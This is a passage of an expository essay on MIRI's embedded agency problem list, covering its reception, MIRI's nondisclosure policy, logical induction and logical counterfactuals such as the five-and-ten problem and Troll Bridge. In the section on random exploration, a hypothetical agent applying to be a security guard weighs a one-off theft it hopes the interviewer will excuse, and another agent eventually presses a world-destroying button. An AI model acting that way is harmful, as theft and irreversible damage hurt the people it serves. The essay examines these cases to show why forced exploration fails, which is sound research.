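Hilbert's list offers him some support. The continuum hypothesis could go on it only because Cantor had already defined what it means for one infinity to be larger than another, and the sixth problem's question about gases couldn't be stated precisely until Grad's rule. But the undefined word "process" in the tenth problem did no harm, because the rest of the sentence was exact. People can be confused about one part of a problem and still state the rest precisely, and MIRI's case for informality doesn't show that all ten of its problems were too confused for that.

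### Recognising a result

The main objection to an informal list is that outsiders can't tell what would count as a result. Much of the evidence for this comes from Soares himself. He says that people have to judge deconfusion mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. He knew of no venue in AI where a researcher could publish that people used to be confused about something and are now a little less so. Part of the difficulty, he thinks, is that such insights usually sound obvious once stated. He apologises that his own papers explain poorly what he had been confused about, and he often found that people who had read MIRI's papers deeply misunderstood the reasons for the work.

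Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, said that most of MIRI's efforts would seem inane to her if she didn't have the concept of deconfusion. Hiring was also a problem because, according to Soares, MIRI had only known how to speed up this research by adding a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician whose research taste closely matched its own.

The best reply is to compare what people can write down before and after the work. Soares says that a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements, and that logical induction, a method published by Garrabrant and others in 2016, is such a theory. He was more excited that a theory now existed at all than by any particular theorem in it. An outsider can check this progress without sharing MIRI's taste, by seeing whether there is a definition with theorems about it and comparing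 it with whatever people had before. Mathematicians accepted Kolmogorov's axioms for probability on similar grounds.

But Kolmogorov's axioms won acceptance because many people used them. Soares grants that machine-learning researchers don't use logical induction, and says that they aren't supposed to. He expects the ideas to become useful once someone has distilled them. His example is Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with notes on electromagnetism before James Clerk Maxwell put the same content into a few equations. The comparison is incomplete because Faraday's notebooks recorded experiments, and anyone with a magnet and a coil of wire could repeat some of them. His contemporaries could therefore tell that he had discovered something before Maxwell wrote the equations. Soares also chooses only successful examples, which can't show how often a small group follows its intuitions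 for years and ends up with nothing.

So the reply works when work on an entry ends in a definition that other people adopt. It is weaker when the only sign of progress is that the researchers feel less confused.

### Revisions and reception

Demski and Garrabrant revised all versions of the list in August 2020, with Demski writing most of the new material. *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”* lists the changes and reports his comment that the old version often gestured at an idea without really explaining it. Several topics that previously had only a few sentences got full sections. None of the listed changes removes an entry or marks one as solved.

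One change goes in the opposite direction. It concerns Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become a worse guide once people start optimising for it. In the law's mildest form, choosing the candidate with the highest score favours those whose scores were raised by measurement error. Suppose that true quality and measurement error are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A candidate who scores 3 then has an expected quality of only 1.5. A Bayesian estimate makes this correction. The 2018 text called such estimates "the end of the story" for this form of the law, which is the closest the survey came to declaring anything finished. The 2020 revision drops that claim and notes that the calculation may be infeasible and that it assumes the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, which Emmy can't count on.

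LessWrong's editors promoted the series and its 2020 update to their curated selection. "Embedded Agents", the opening post, came first in the *2018 Review*, a vote on 75 of that year's posts. Only 59 of 430 eligible voters took part, and a typical post received about 17 votes, so two or three people could move a post by ten places. The organisers doubted that the noise from so few votes had much effect at the top of the ranking. Second place went to "The Rocket Alignment Problem", in which Yudkowsky defends the same kind of research by imagining people who try to reach the Moon before they have calculus. The result is good evidence that the list had prestige in this community, but the community was small and already inclined to agree.

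The written reviews show more clearly what people valued. One reviewer, in *I actually have some understanding of what MIRI's Agent Foundations work is*, called the post the friendliest explanation of MIRI's agenda. Another said it was the first thing they had read about alignment that asked the right questions, and a third had adopted its terms as part of their basic toolkit. The reviewers praised the choice of questions and the way the series explains them, but none mentioned progress on any of the listed problems.

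The survey's reference page shows how much of this research took place outside journals. Demski and Garrabrant give six references for decision theory: four online posts, a MIRI technical report and a preprint. For robust delegation they cite more academic work, including papers from two of the main AI conferences. A philosopher or computer scientist starting on logical counterfactuals in 2018 would have had to begin with blog posts.

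### Work on the entries

Less than a month after the opening post, Soares made the first claim since the list appeared to have solved one of MIRI's posed problems. He wrote that while working on something else he had "stumbled across a solution" to the original version of the tiling agents problem. A tiling agent approves a successor of the same general design, which approves another, and so on, so the problem is closely related to Vingean reflection. He mentioned the solution in passing. In a footnote he added that he wasn't spending much time on papers and that one would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually", but none seems to have followed.

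Dehn's early solution of Hilbert's third problem also got a footnote, but that one cited the proof. Soares may well have been right about tiling agents, but nobody outside MIRI could check his solution or build on it.

The subsystem alignment entry had the clearest effect on later vocabulary. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, published "Risks from Learned Optimization", which uses the term "mesa-optimizer" for an optimiser that arises inside another. According to *Updates and additions to “Embedded Agency”*, Demski and Garrabrant then replaced their own terms, "optimization daemons" and "inner optimizers", with "mesa-optimizer". But the original survey already cited a draft of the paper, as Demski and Garrabrant note on the reference page. The entry and the paper came out of the same conversations, so the work can't be credited to the list alone.

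Two other lines of research came from people at or close to MIRI. *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* (2020) names them as the most interesting work MIRI had written up publicly that year. Garrabrant's Cartesian Frames describes mathematically the different ways to draw a line between an agent and its environment. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the true world.

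There is less evidence of use outside this circle. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) lists a "theory of embedded agency" among the future plans of his research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, so the subject had reached a university, at least as planned work. Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) starts from AIXI and covers several of the same difficulties. It cites Demski and Garrabrant as related prior work on one of them, the assumption that an agent has a privileged position in the universe.

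Nobody seems to have received credit for resolving an entry on the list. When Soares listed MIRI's conceptual progress in 2018, he named logical induction, several decision theories and some results about cooperation between programs, all of which were older than the list. He considered logical induction an interesting hint about how probability works in mathematics, but not a full answer. He also counted early statements of problems, including corrigibility and subsystem alignment, as progress. That makes sense if stating a problem is a large part of solving it, but it also meant that MIRI could report progress on an entry before anyone had solved any part of it. The list also had no counterpart to Weyl's "honors class", and nobody reviewed the status of each entry as Bieberbach and Browder did for Hilbert's problems.

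### MIRI's position

As a nonprofit rather than a university department, MIRI had no students to assign to the entries and no degrees to award for solving them. In the same November 2018 post, Soares announced a policy that made the research even harder to follow. MIRI would keep most results internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit to safety.

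Part of Soares's reasoning was that publishing some insights about alignment could be dangerous. An insight might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer tracks an upper and a lower bound for each number. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a similar insight about alignment would be safe to publish. But an insight might instead resemble probability theory, which can't classify a picture of a cat by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. Publishing an insight like that could help people build powerful systems before anyone knew how to align them. Soares thought it very difficult to tell in advance which kind an insight would be.

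Soares's other reasons were about speed. He believed there was little time before someone built dangerous AI, and he didn't want to spend it explaining half-formed ideas to people who wouldn't use them. Researchers had also told him they thought more freely in closed retreats, where they didn't have to worry about the consequences of every idea. His reasons are coherent, and he was candid about the drawbacks. He expected the policy to make it harder to recruit and judge new researchers, raise money, get outside criticism, and help people elsewhere working on the same questions.

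Those drawbacks are especially harmful to a problem list, because a list works by getting strangers to try the problems. The policy applied mainly to newer research that MIRI had begun in 2017, in which engineers wrote software to test its intuitions, and work on embedded agency continued partly in public. But the unpublished solution about tiling agents shows that the habit of not writing things up affected the older problems as well. That habit also weakens the best defence of informality, which is that a definition proves its worth when other people take it up, because they have to be able to read it first.

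Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported "limited progress" on the newer research. Soares, quoted there, said that it had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. These judgments were about the newer research, not the embedded agency list. The public work that MIRI singled out as most interesting that year was much closer to the list than to the research it was giving up. Money wasn't the immediate problem, since MIRI described its funding as good and had projected a budget of about $6.8 million for 2020.

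The list lost its institutional home in 2024, when MIRI closed its agent foundations team. By then MIRI wanted to persuade policymakers and the public that governments should shut down frontier AI development. MIRI (2024) announced that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Demski, posting as abramdemski (2024), wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of 2024 on the discussions that led to the closure and on looking for other work. Less than six years after the embedded agency list appeared, he was out of a job and applying for grants. Hilbert, by contrast, kept his chair at Göttingen for three decades after the Paris lecture, and people could bring him solutions there.

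## Logical uncertainty, an entry that acquired a test

Logical uncertainty is the entry on the embedded agency list that has come closest to a recognised solution. The usual example is a digit of π that nobody has computed, such as the one in decimal place 10¹⁰⁰. Arithmetic already determines that digit, but someone who has to bet on it today should still give each of the ten possible values about one chance in ten.

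### Why probability theory doesn't help

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) separates two kinds of ignorance with the example of a computer whose program you know. You may be unsure of its output because you haven't seen its input, which might depend on a coin toss. Or you may know the input but not have had time to work out the result. You have to look at the coin to remove the first kind of ignorance, but you can remove the second just by thinking. Bayes' theorem describes how to learn from observations, such as seeing how the coin landed.

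The ordinary laws of probability don't permit the second kind of uncertainty. Under one of them, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the distant digit of π is a 7. Then "the digit is a 7" follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a reasoner who obeys the law must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same reasoning makes the probability zero. The reasoner can never assign a probability of one in ten, and only someone who has computed the digit can tell whether the correct probability is one or zero. I. J. Good had recognised the difficulty by 1950.

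One repair is to enforce the law only once somebody has proved that A implies B, as the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested in 1967. This permits a probability of 10%, but it also permits 99%, because the rule doesn't specify what to believe before then.

Another repair is to start with some probabilities for mathematical statements and treat each new theorem as an observation, but Demski and Garrabrant explain why this fails. No computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a rich enough theory, so the agent starts without any correct hypothesis. As it learns more true theorems, its beliefs swing wildly instead of settling.

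The standard argument for the laws of probability is also too strong for a reasoner with limited time. Bruno de Finetti and others argued that rational people have probabilities that protect them from Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are certain to lose them money. But if you sell a bet that pays $1 if the digit is 7 for ten cents, and the bookmaker who buys it has already computed that it is, you are certain to lose 90 cents. Only someone who knows every logical truth is safe from every such bookmaker. Hacking, and later Ellery Eells in 1990, wanted a weaker form of protection that a limited reasoner could achieve.

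### Seventeen requirements

By 2014 MIRI had divided the problem in two. Soares and Fallenstein asked what a reasoner should count as a possibility when it can't yet tell which possibilities are contradictory, and how probable each should be initially. Their rough answer to the first question was to keep any assignment of true and false that looks consistent so far and discard it once a contradiction appears. The second question, their problem of logical priors, had no agreed standard for a good answer.

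Garrabrant and colleagues faced the same difficulty, writing that it was "not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". They collected 17 requirements that philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists had proposed. For example, a computer should be able to carry out the method, about 80% of the statements the method rates as 80% likely should be true, and the method should expect its future beliefs to be more accurate than its present ones.

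No method can meet all 17. In 1964 Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner who sees more and more instances of a general law, and in the limit all of them, should become certain of the law. Marcus Hutter and others defined probabilities that behave this way, but in 2013 Will Sawin and Demski proved that no computer can approximate them. Gaifman's requirement conflicts with computability and with the demand that beliefs become logically consistent in the long run. Researchers therefore had to decide which requirements to give up before they could solve the problem.

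### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it's false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 10% has to buy or sell its shares at ten cents. The reasoner sets new prices every day.

Meanwhile a slow theorem prover works in the background. In the standard example, by day n it has found every theorem of ordinary arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner has to give good prices to sentences that the prover won't reach for a long time.

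The traders are computer programs that look for mistakes in the prices. Each day a trader buys and sells shares of sentences, depending on the prices so far. Its running time on day n can't exceed some fixed polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³. A trader can run for longer as the days pass, but it can't simply compute an enormously distant digit of π.

To tell whether a trader is winning, one needs to value shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Garrabrant and his co-authors value them in every "world" that is still plausible. A world marks each sentence true or false, and it is plausible on day n if it agrees with the theorems found by then and with the simplest rules of logic, such as that "A and B" is true exactly when A and B both are. Soares and Fallenstein had sketched a similar answer. A trader's holdings can be worth different amounts in different plausible worlds.

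A trader exploits the market if the value of its holdings, over all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover proves the statement on day 20, the trader has risked at most $10. From then on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so the trader gains 50 cents a day.

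A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but can't prove either A or B alone. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once the prover finds "A or B", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader has made at least $5 without knowing which sentence is true. If the reasoner kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase forever.

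The logical induction criterion is that

no trader that computes its trades in polynomial time exploits the market.

A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that meets this criterion. The criterion is a weaker form of protection against Dutch books, of the general kind that Hacking and Eells had wanted. A trader may still make some money from the reasoner, but no fast program can make unlimited money at limited risk.

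### How the algorithm sets its prices

The main obstacle is that prices and trades depend on each other. For example, a sentence might state that its own price today is below 50 cents. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell. If a trader switches abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price works for the reasoner.

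Garrabrant and his co-authors therefore require each trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. A trader might buy 1 − 2p shares when the price is p dollars, where a negative number means selling. It buys below 50 cents, sells above, and does nothing at exactly 50 cents. If a trader buys at every price, the reasoner can set the price at $1, where buying can't make a profit. For many sentences at once, L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm finds close enough approximations by trying one set of prices after another, and it can limit a given trader's profit on day n to 1/2ⁿ dollars in every world. The total profit then never reaches $1, because 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on stays below 1.

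That defeats a single trader whose strategy the algorithm has access to, but there are infinitely many traders, so the algorithm combines them into one large firm.

1. List all the traders and let the kth join the firm on day k, so that the firm has only finitely many members on any day.
2. Give each trader a budget of b dollars, and shrink any trade that could lose more than that in some plausible world. Nobody knows how much a successful trader needs to risk, so the firm includes a copy of each trader for every whole-number budget.
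3. Scale down the trades of the kth trader with budget b by a factor of 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The firm's possible losses then add up to at most $2.

If any trader on the list could exploit the market, one of its copies would have a large enough budget to do so. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of that copy's unlimited gains and could lose at most $2 on the others, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the algorithm sets each day's prices so that the firm always gains less than $1. Therefore no trader on the list exploits the market.

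### What a logical inductor learns

Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm to meet only two of their 17 requirements: that a computer can run it and that nobody can exploit it in practice. They proved that ten of the others follow. Most of the proofs describe a trader who would get rich if the algorithm failed the requirement.

The simplest example is that each price eventually settles down. If the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could buy one share at 40, sell it at 60 and start again. It would never own more than one share, so its risk would stay small while its profits grew without limit.

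A second property is that a logical inductor learns patterns among theorems before they are proved. Suppose a fast program produces a list of theorems whose proofs get longer very quickly. The price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1, even if the prover won't reach that sentence for another million years. For instance, a very slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, although no proof covers every input at once. A logical inductor eventually becomes confident that the next output will be one of the three, long before anyone could run the program to check. Garrabrant and his co-authors compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, whose unproved claims kept turning out to be right.

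A third theorem applies to a sequence of sentences, each stating that a particular digit of π is a 7, where the digits lie too far out for anyone to compute in time. If no fast method can pick out places where 7s are more or less common than one in ten, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches ten cents. A market that kept the price at nine cents would lose to a trader who bought a little of each sentence, since about a tenth of them would pay out. The theorem has to assume this unpredictability because nobody has proved it for π, or even proved that a tenth of π's digits are 7s.

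There is also a result about self-trust, which is relevant to the entry on Vingean reflection. Roughly, if you told a logical inductor that it would later think some sentence at least 95% likely, it would now give that sentence a probability of about 95% or more. The result avoids the usual paradoxes of self-reference because traders can't react to infinitely fine differences in price. It covers only an agent's trust in its own later beliefs, so it doesn't show how to trust a successor that might have different goals.

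### Guarantees only in the long run

These theorems describe what happens as the number of days goes to infinity, so they don't constrain the price for the digit in place 10¹⁰⁰ on any particular day. Garrabrant and his co-authors prove that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. A reasoner could therefore price "the digit is a 9" at 99 cents for a billion days and still meet the criterion. The criterion rules out making that kind of mistake forever, but the original puzzle was about what to believe today.

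No one can remove this weakness by calculating how long to wait. Suppose a program could give, for every theorem and every margin of error, a day after which the price stays within that margin of $1. You could then take any sentence and search for a proof while checking its price against the days the program gives. If the sentence is a theorem, you will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price settles below $1, so it will eventually be outside some margin after the day given for that margin. Either way, you would learn whether the sentence has a proof. No algorithm can do that for every sentence, for essentially the same reason that none can solve the halting problem, so the program can't exist.

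The algorithm is also far too slow to use. Garrabrant and colleagues call its running time "abysmal". They compare it with Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which cannot be run but shares its basic idea with many practical methods that combine the advice of several experts. Users cannot direct a logical inductor's computation toward sentences relevant to a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

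The algorithm fails the requirements for speed and direction as well as Gaifman's, so it fails three of the 17. Garrabrant and his co-authors consider the outcome unclear for the remaining two. One is that a reasoner should give sensible answers about what would follow from a false statement, which an agent also needs to do when it evaluates actions it won't take. The other is that a new theory should get credit for explaining facts that were already known. For example, general relativity gained strong support by explaining an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had measured long before.

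### A test that arrived with its answer

When Dehn started on Hilbert's third problem, he knew he was looking for two tetrahedra with certain properties. Nobody in 2015 could have set out to find a logical inductor, because the criterion didn't exist yet. It appeared in September 2016 in the same paper as the algorithm that meets it.

This order of events gives some reason to suspect that researchers chose a test they already knew how to pass. But most of the requirements were decades old and came from people with no connection to MIRI. The algorithm meets twelve of the requirements, and ten of those follow from the criterion without anyone having built them in separately. A criterion invented just to suit one algorithm would be unlikely to satisfy so many older requirements.

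But Garrabrant and colleagues both compiled the list and decided which failures were acceptable. A philosopher who cared most about Gaifman's requirement, or an engineer who cared most about speed, might have scored the result much lower. The criterion also limits traders to polynomial time, which is an arbitrary choice. Garrabrant and colleagues made it partly for mathematical convenience, and they say that linear time would work just as well for the general method. The resulting inductors would be faster but would notice fewer patterns. By contrast, changing the details of Turing's machine never changed what it could compute. The logical induction criterion is more like a family of definitions, with one for each limit on the traders.

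The criterion did give later researchers definite questions to work on, whereas before 2016 there were only competing lists of what a good reasoner ought to do. Researchers can now ask whether a new algorithm meets the criterion, or how much running time a logical inductor needs for its prices to settle faster. Grad's rule did something similar for Hilbert's question about gases.

### Why the survey kept the entry open

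Two years later, logical uncertainty was still among the major open problems in the embedded agency survey. Garrabrant, a lead author of both works, helped to list it as open even though he had the most to gain from declaring it solved. The 2016 paper likewise offers logical induction only as a "partial solution".

In their survey, Demski and Garrabrant mention logical induction in a single sentence, as "an early attempt" to do for mathematical uncertainty what Solomonoff did for prediction. They explain what is missing in terms of reasoning in general, without going through the theorems to show where each falls short. In Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis must assign a probability to every observation. But a physicist may know a theory's equations without being able to solve them, and so can't tell whether an experimental result counts for or against the theory. They therefore think that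 without a way to combine logic and probability, we don't properly understand even ordinary learning from evidence.

Logical induction might extend to this case. "Logical Induction" (2016) suggests that some of the shares could be in facts about the world, such as the pixels of a webcam image, and others in mathematical sentences, but it leaves the idea for later work. The same market would then learn about both. A reasoner built this way would still have the same weak guarantees about when its beliefs become good. Those guarantees fall short of the foundations that Demski and Garrabrant want.

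### Reception

A shorter version of the work passed peer review within a year. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) presented the criterion in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* at TARK, a conference on rationality and knowledge for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. The title uses the philosophers' name for the problem. Logical omniscience means knowing every consequence of what you believe, which a theory of limited reasoners cannot assume.

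In October 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work that had doubted the value of MIRI's technical research, announced $3.75 million for MIRI over three years. One reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding. It said its technical advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of MIRI's research. The review shows that at least one respected outsider admired the result, but the reviewer was anonymous and already interested in AI safety.

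The 2016 paper predicted that logical inductors could replace the all-knowing reasoners of game theory and economics. At TARK in 2023, Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer presented a related theory of rational choice for agents that may have to bet on distant digits of π or play games against one another. Demski came from MIRI, but Conitzer is an established computer scientist who works on game theory, so the approach had spread beyond MIRI.

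This is recognition for a good theorem, but not for a solved problem. Anyone with the training can check that the algorithm meets the criterion, but whether meeting it solves logical uncertainty is a separate judgement. The people best placed to judge, including Soares, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, said it does not. Kolmogorov's axioms won acceptance because people with opposing ideas of probability used them. Logical induction would need a similar range of users, but its algorithm is slow and its guarantees apply only in the long run, so most of them have little to use so far.

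## Logical counterfactuals, an entry without an agreed test

Researchers have no agreed condition that would show that an agent reasons well about logical counterfactuals. They don't even have a candidate to debate, as they do for logical uncertainty with the logical induction criterion. They do have precise examples of agents that reason badly about actions they won't take, and theorems that explain why.

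### Five dollars or ten

In the standard example, an agent that cares only about money chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The right answer is obvious, so any difficulty comes from how the agent reasons.

A common way to evaluate an action is to ask how probable each outcome is given that action. But an agent that knows its own program may be able to work out what it will do. If it is certain that it will take the $5, then the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, and

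P(gets $10 | takes $10) = P(gets $10 and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0,

which has no value. The agent can't compare the bills, because one side of the comparison is undefined.

An agent that relies on logical proofs never divides by zero, but it can do something worse. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with two short programs, one for the agent (A) and one for its world (U):

```
A():
    search for a long time for proofs of
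        (A() = 5 → U() = x) and (A() = 10 → U() = y)
        where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10
    if some proof has x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10

U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5
```

The agent receives whichever bill it takes. The arrow is the "if … then" of formal logic, which is true whenever the "if" part is false. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no proof that the $5 bill is worth more and so to take the $10 by default.

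Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes $5 it gets $5, and if it takes $10 it gets $0".

1. Suppose P has a proof that the agent can find. In P, x is 5 and y is 0, so the agent takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the world pays $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and the "if" part is false.
3. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can carry out this reasoning itself, since it has both programs.
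4. Löb's theorem states that if a system proves that the provability of P would imply P, then it proves P. So P is provable.
5. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof and takes the $5.

The reasoning is circular but valid, and P is true. The claim that the agent would get nothing for taking the $10 bill is true only because the agent never takes it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. More thinking doesn't help, since the agent found the proof by thinking. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* credits Fallenstein with first noticing that such proofs are a problem for Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT).

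People don't get stuck like this. Someone who knows they will take the $10 may think they'd have to be blind to take the $5, but they still see that the $5 is worse. Demski and Garrabrant use the example because it shows that nobody can say formally what "would" means, even when the agent knows everything about its world. They aren't worried that a future AI system will pass up money because of Löb's theorem.

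### Changing the order of the search

The agent's program is slightly rigged, as Demski and Garrabrant admit, because it takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 otherwise. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what the two bills pay and act on the first one it found. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the $10, because the genuine proof is very short. But spurious proofs can also be short. If someone rewrites the world's program to do the same thing in a more complicated way, the genuine proof gets longer while the spurious one hardly changes, so the agent finds the spurious one first.

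*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) analyzes how much search order matters for a simple class of agents. These agents can determine whether any given statement is provable in arithmetic. For each action, the agent tries the possible payoffs in a fixed order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the highest recorded payoff.

Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent records either the true payoff of an action or the payoff it tried first. If arithmetic proves a false payoff for an action, it also proves that the agent won't take that action. Every claim about the action's payoff then follows, so the agent records whichever it tries first. If it tries $0 first for the $10 bill and $5 first for the $5 bill, it will take the $5. If it tries $10 first for both bills, it will take the $10. Trying the highest possible payoff first for every action is the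 only order that guarantees the best result in every world of this kind.

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* describes a similar algorithm that goes through the outcomes from best to worst. It works when an agent evaluates its own actions, but it can fail badly when used to judge what another program should have done. Suppose the answers High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm is evaluating a program that always answers Low. Arithmetic proves that the program doesn't answer Med, so "if it answers Med, it gets 3" counts as true. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it recommends Med.

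### Playing chicken

Starting with the highest payoff works for much the same reason as an earlier repair by Vladimir Nesov, which Vladimir Slepnev reported in 2011. In that repair, which researchers call "playing chicken with the universe", the agent first looks for a proof that it won't take some action. If it finds one, it takes that action immediately. Taking the action would make the proof wrong, and a sound formal system proves nothing false, so the agent never finds such a proof. It therefore can't start from "I won't take the $10" and derive that the $10 bill is worthless.

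Benson-Tilsen finds the rule unsatisfying even though his theorem favours it. The agent deliberately sabotages its self-knowledge, and it might not keep the rule if it could rewrite its program. The rule is also hard to extend to agents that use probabilities. *Two issues with playing chicken with the universe* adds that the rule covers only proofs about the action itself. An agent might prove something about a fact closely tied to its action, such as a brain scan that someone used to predict that action, and derive the same kind of nonsense from that.

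### Exploring at random

Demski and Garrabrant respond to the common suggestion that a real agent is never certain what it will do, because its hardware might fail. They give two reasons why this uncertainty often doesn't help. First, an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still fall for the spurious proof within that 95%. Second, even when uncertainty removes the 0/0, the resulting predictions may be bad. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because only a malfunctioning agent would do it, so it may keep going left whatever is on the right.

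A better approach is to make the agent try each action occasionally. If it picks a bill at random in 1% of rounds, then over 1,000 rounds it will try each bill about five times this way and learn that the $10 bill is worth more. The agent must be unable to predict which rounds are random, or it could treat them as a special case and learn nothing from them about the ordinary rounds.

But doing something once, unpredictably, may have different consequences from doing it as a habit. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that applies for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its program. A single random theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer can't foresee it or may excuse it as a one-off. If the agent concludes that stealing is worthwhile and makes it a policy, the interviewer will see the policy and reject the agent. Forced exploration can also be dangerous.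 Demski points out in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* that an agent with a button that destroys the world would eventually press it.

### Asking a logical inductor

A logical inductor, the market-like reasoner from the 2016 paper, can assign probabilities between 0 and 1 to what its own program will do until it has had time to compute the answer. An agent could therefore use it to estimate the expected payoff given each action and choose the action with the highest estimate, usually without dividing zero by zero.

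The weak point is how a market handles conditional bets. A bet on what happens if the agent takes the $10 is refunded if the agent takes the $5. If the agent never takes the $10, a trader who bets that the bill is worthless never loses money, and nobody can profit by correcting the price. The agent has to explore sometimes for such traders to lose money, which brings back the security guard problem.

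### Troll Bridge

Demski's *Troll Bridge*, with mathematics by Sam Eisenstat, gives one example that counts against playing chicken, exploration and logical inductors. An agent wants to cross a bridge, but a troll will blow the bridge up if the agent crosses "for a dumb reason". The agent gets 10 for crossing safely, −10 for being blown up and 0 for staying off the bridge.

In the purely logical version, the agent's formal system is arithmetic, and the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. It can reason as follows.

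1. Suppose I can prove that crossing leads to −10, and I cross anyway.
2. I would cross only if I had also proved that crossing leads to 0 or 10. Since I do cross, these results contradict each other, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
3. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and I get −10.
4. So if I can prove that crossing leads to −10, it does. By Löb's theorem, I can prove it.

The agent stays off the bridge. Demski objects that the agent is certain the bridge would have exploded, when it should be unsure. He doesn't object to the refusal itself in this version, because an agent that acts only on proofs can't prove that its own logic is consistent.

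Refusing to cross becomes a mistake when the agent reasons with probabilities. The agent now crosses if the expected payoff is higher, and a chicken rule makes it take any action to which it assigns probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of this rule. A similar argument makes the agent certain that crossing would end in disaster, however unlikely it thinks the rule is to apply. Demski notes that the agent would refuse even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001. With so small a loss, even a one-in-a-million chance of crossing safely would be worth taking.

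The same problem affects an agent that explores, if the troll also counts exploration as a dumb reason to cross. Demski reports that an exploring agent with a logical inductor might cross safely for a long time, earning 10 on each crossing, until it finds the proof and stops. He does not give the details.

Demski calls this a catch-22 because agents need something like the chicken rule to avoid spurious proofs, but the same rule hurts them in Troll Bridge. An agent that ignores proofs and learns by trial and error can do better. If it starts optimistic about the bridge, it crosses, gets the reward of 10, and keeps crossing.

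### No condition for success

Eisenstat first constructed the example to refute a definition of logical counterfactuals that Garrabrant had conjectured. Under that definition, roughly, an action would lead to an outcome if arithmetic has a short proof that it does, and only a much longer proof, or none, that it leads to the opposite outcome. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes an agent that takes action 1 only if it can prove that the action pays 10. The action pays 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise. Arithmetic proves that action 1 leads to 0 and can't prove the opposite. So by Garrabrant's definition, if the agent had taken action 1, it would have got 0 and arithmetic would have been inconsistent.

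Eisenstat's proof is rigorous, but it refutes the conjecture only for someone who agrees that this verdict is wrong. He calls it wrong "in an intuitive, informal sense", and supports the intuition by pointing out that the proof runs backwards, from the action to the search that caused it. In Judea Pearl's theory of causation, one evaluates an action by cutting its links to its causes and following only its effects. Eisenstat thinks the example shows that logic still has no good counterpart to this.

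Mathematicians could accept Dehn's answer to Hilbert's third problem without sharing his intuitions, but intuitions about Troll Bridge differ. One reader thought the agent's reasoning could be sane, because an agent that crosses must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so must have proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem only an inconsistent system can do that, so the agent should not cross. Demski granted that this reasoning isn't obviously pathological, but replied that a chess player has to work out a move's consequences before deciding that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise the player may avoid a good move only because it looks insane, when it looks insane only because the player avoids it.

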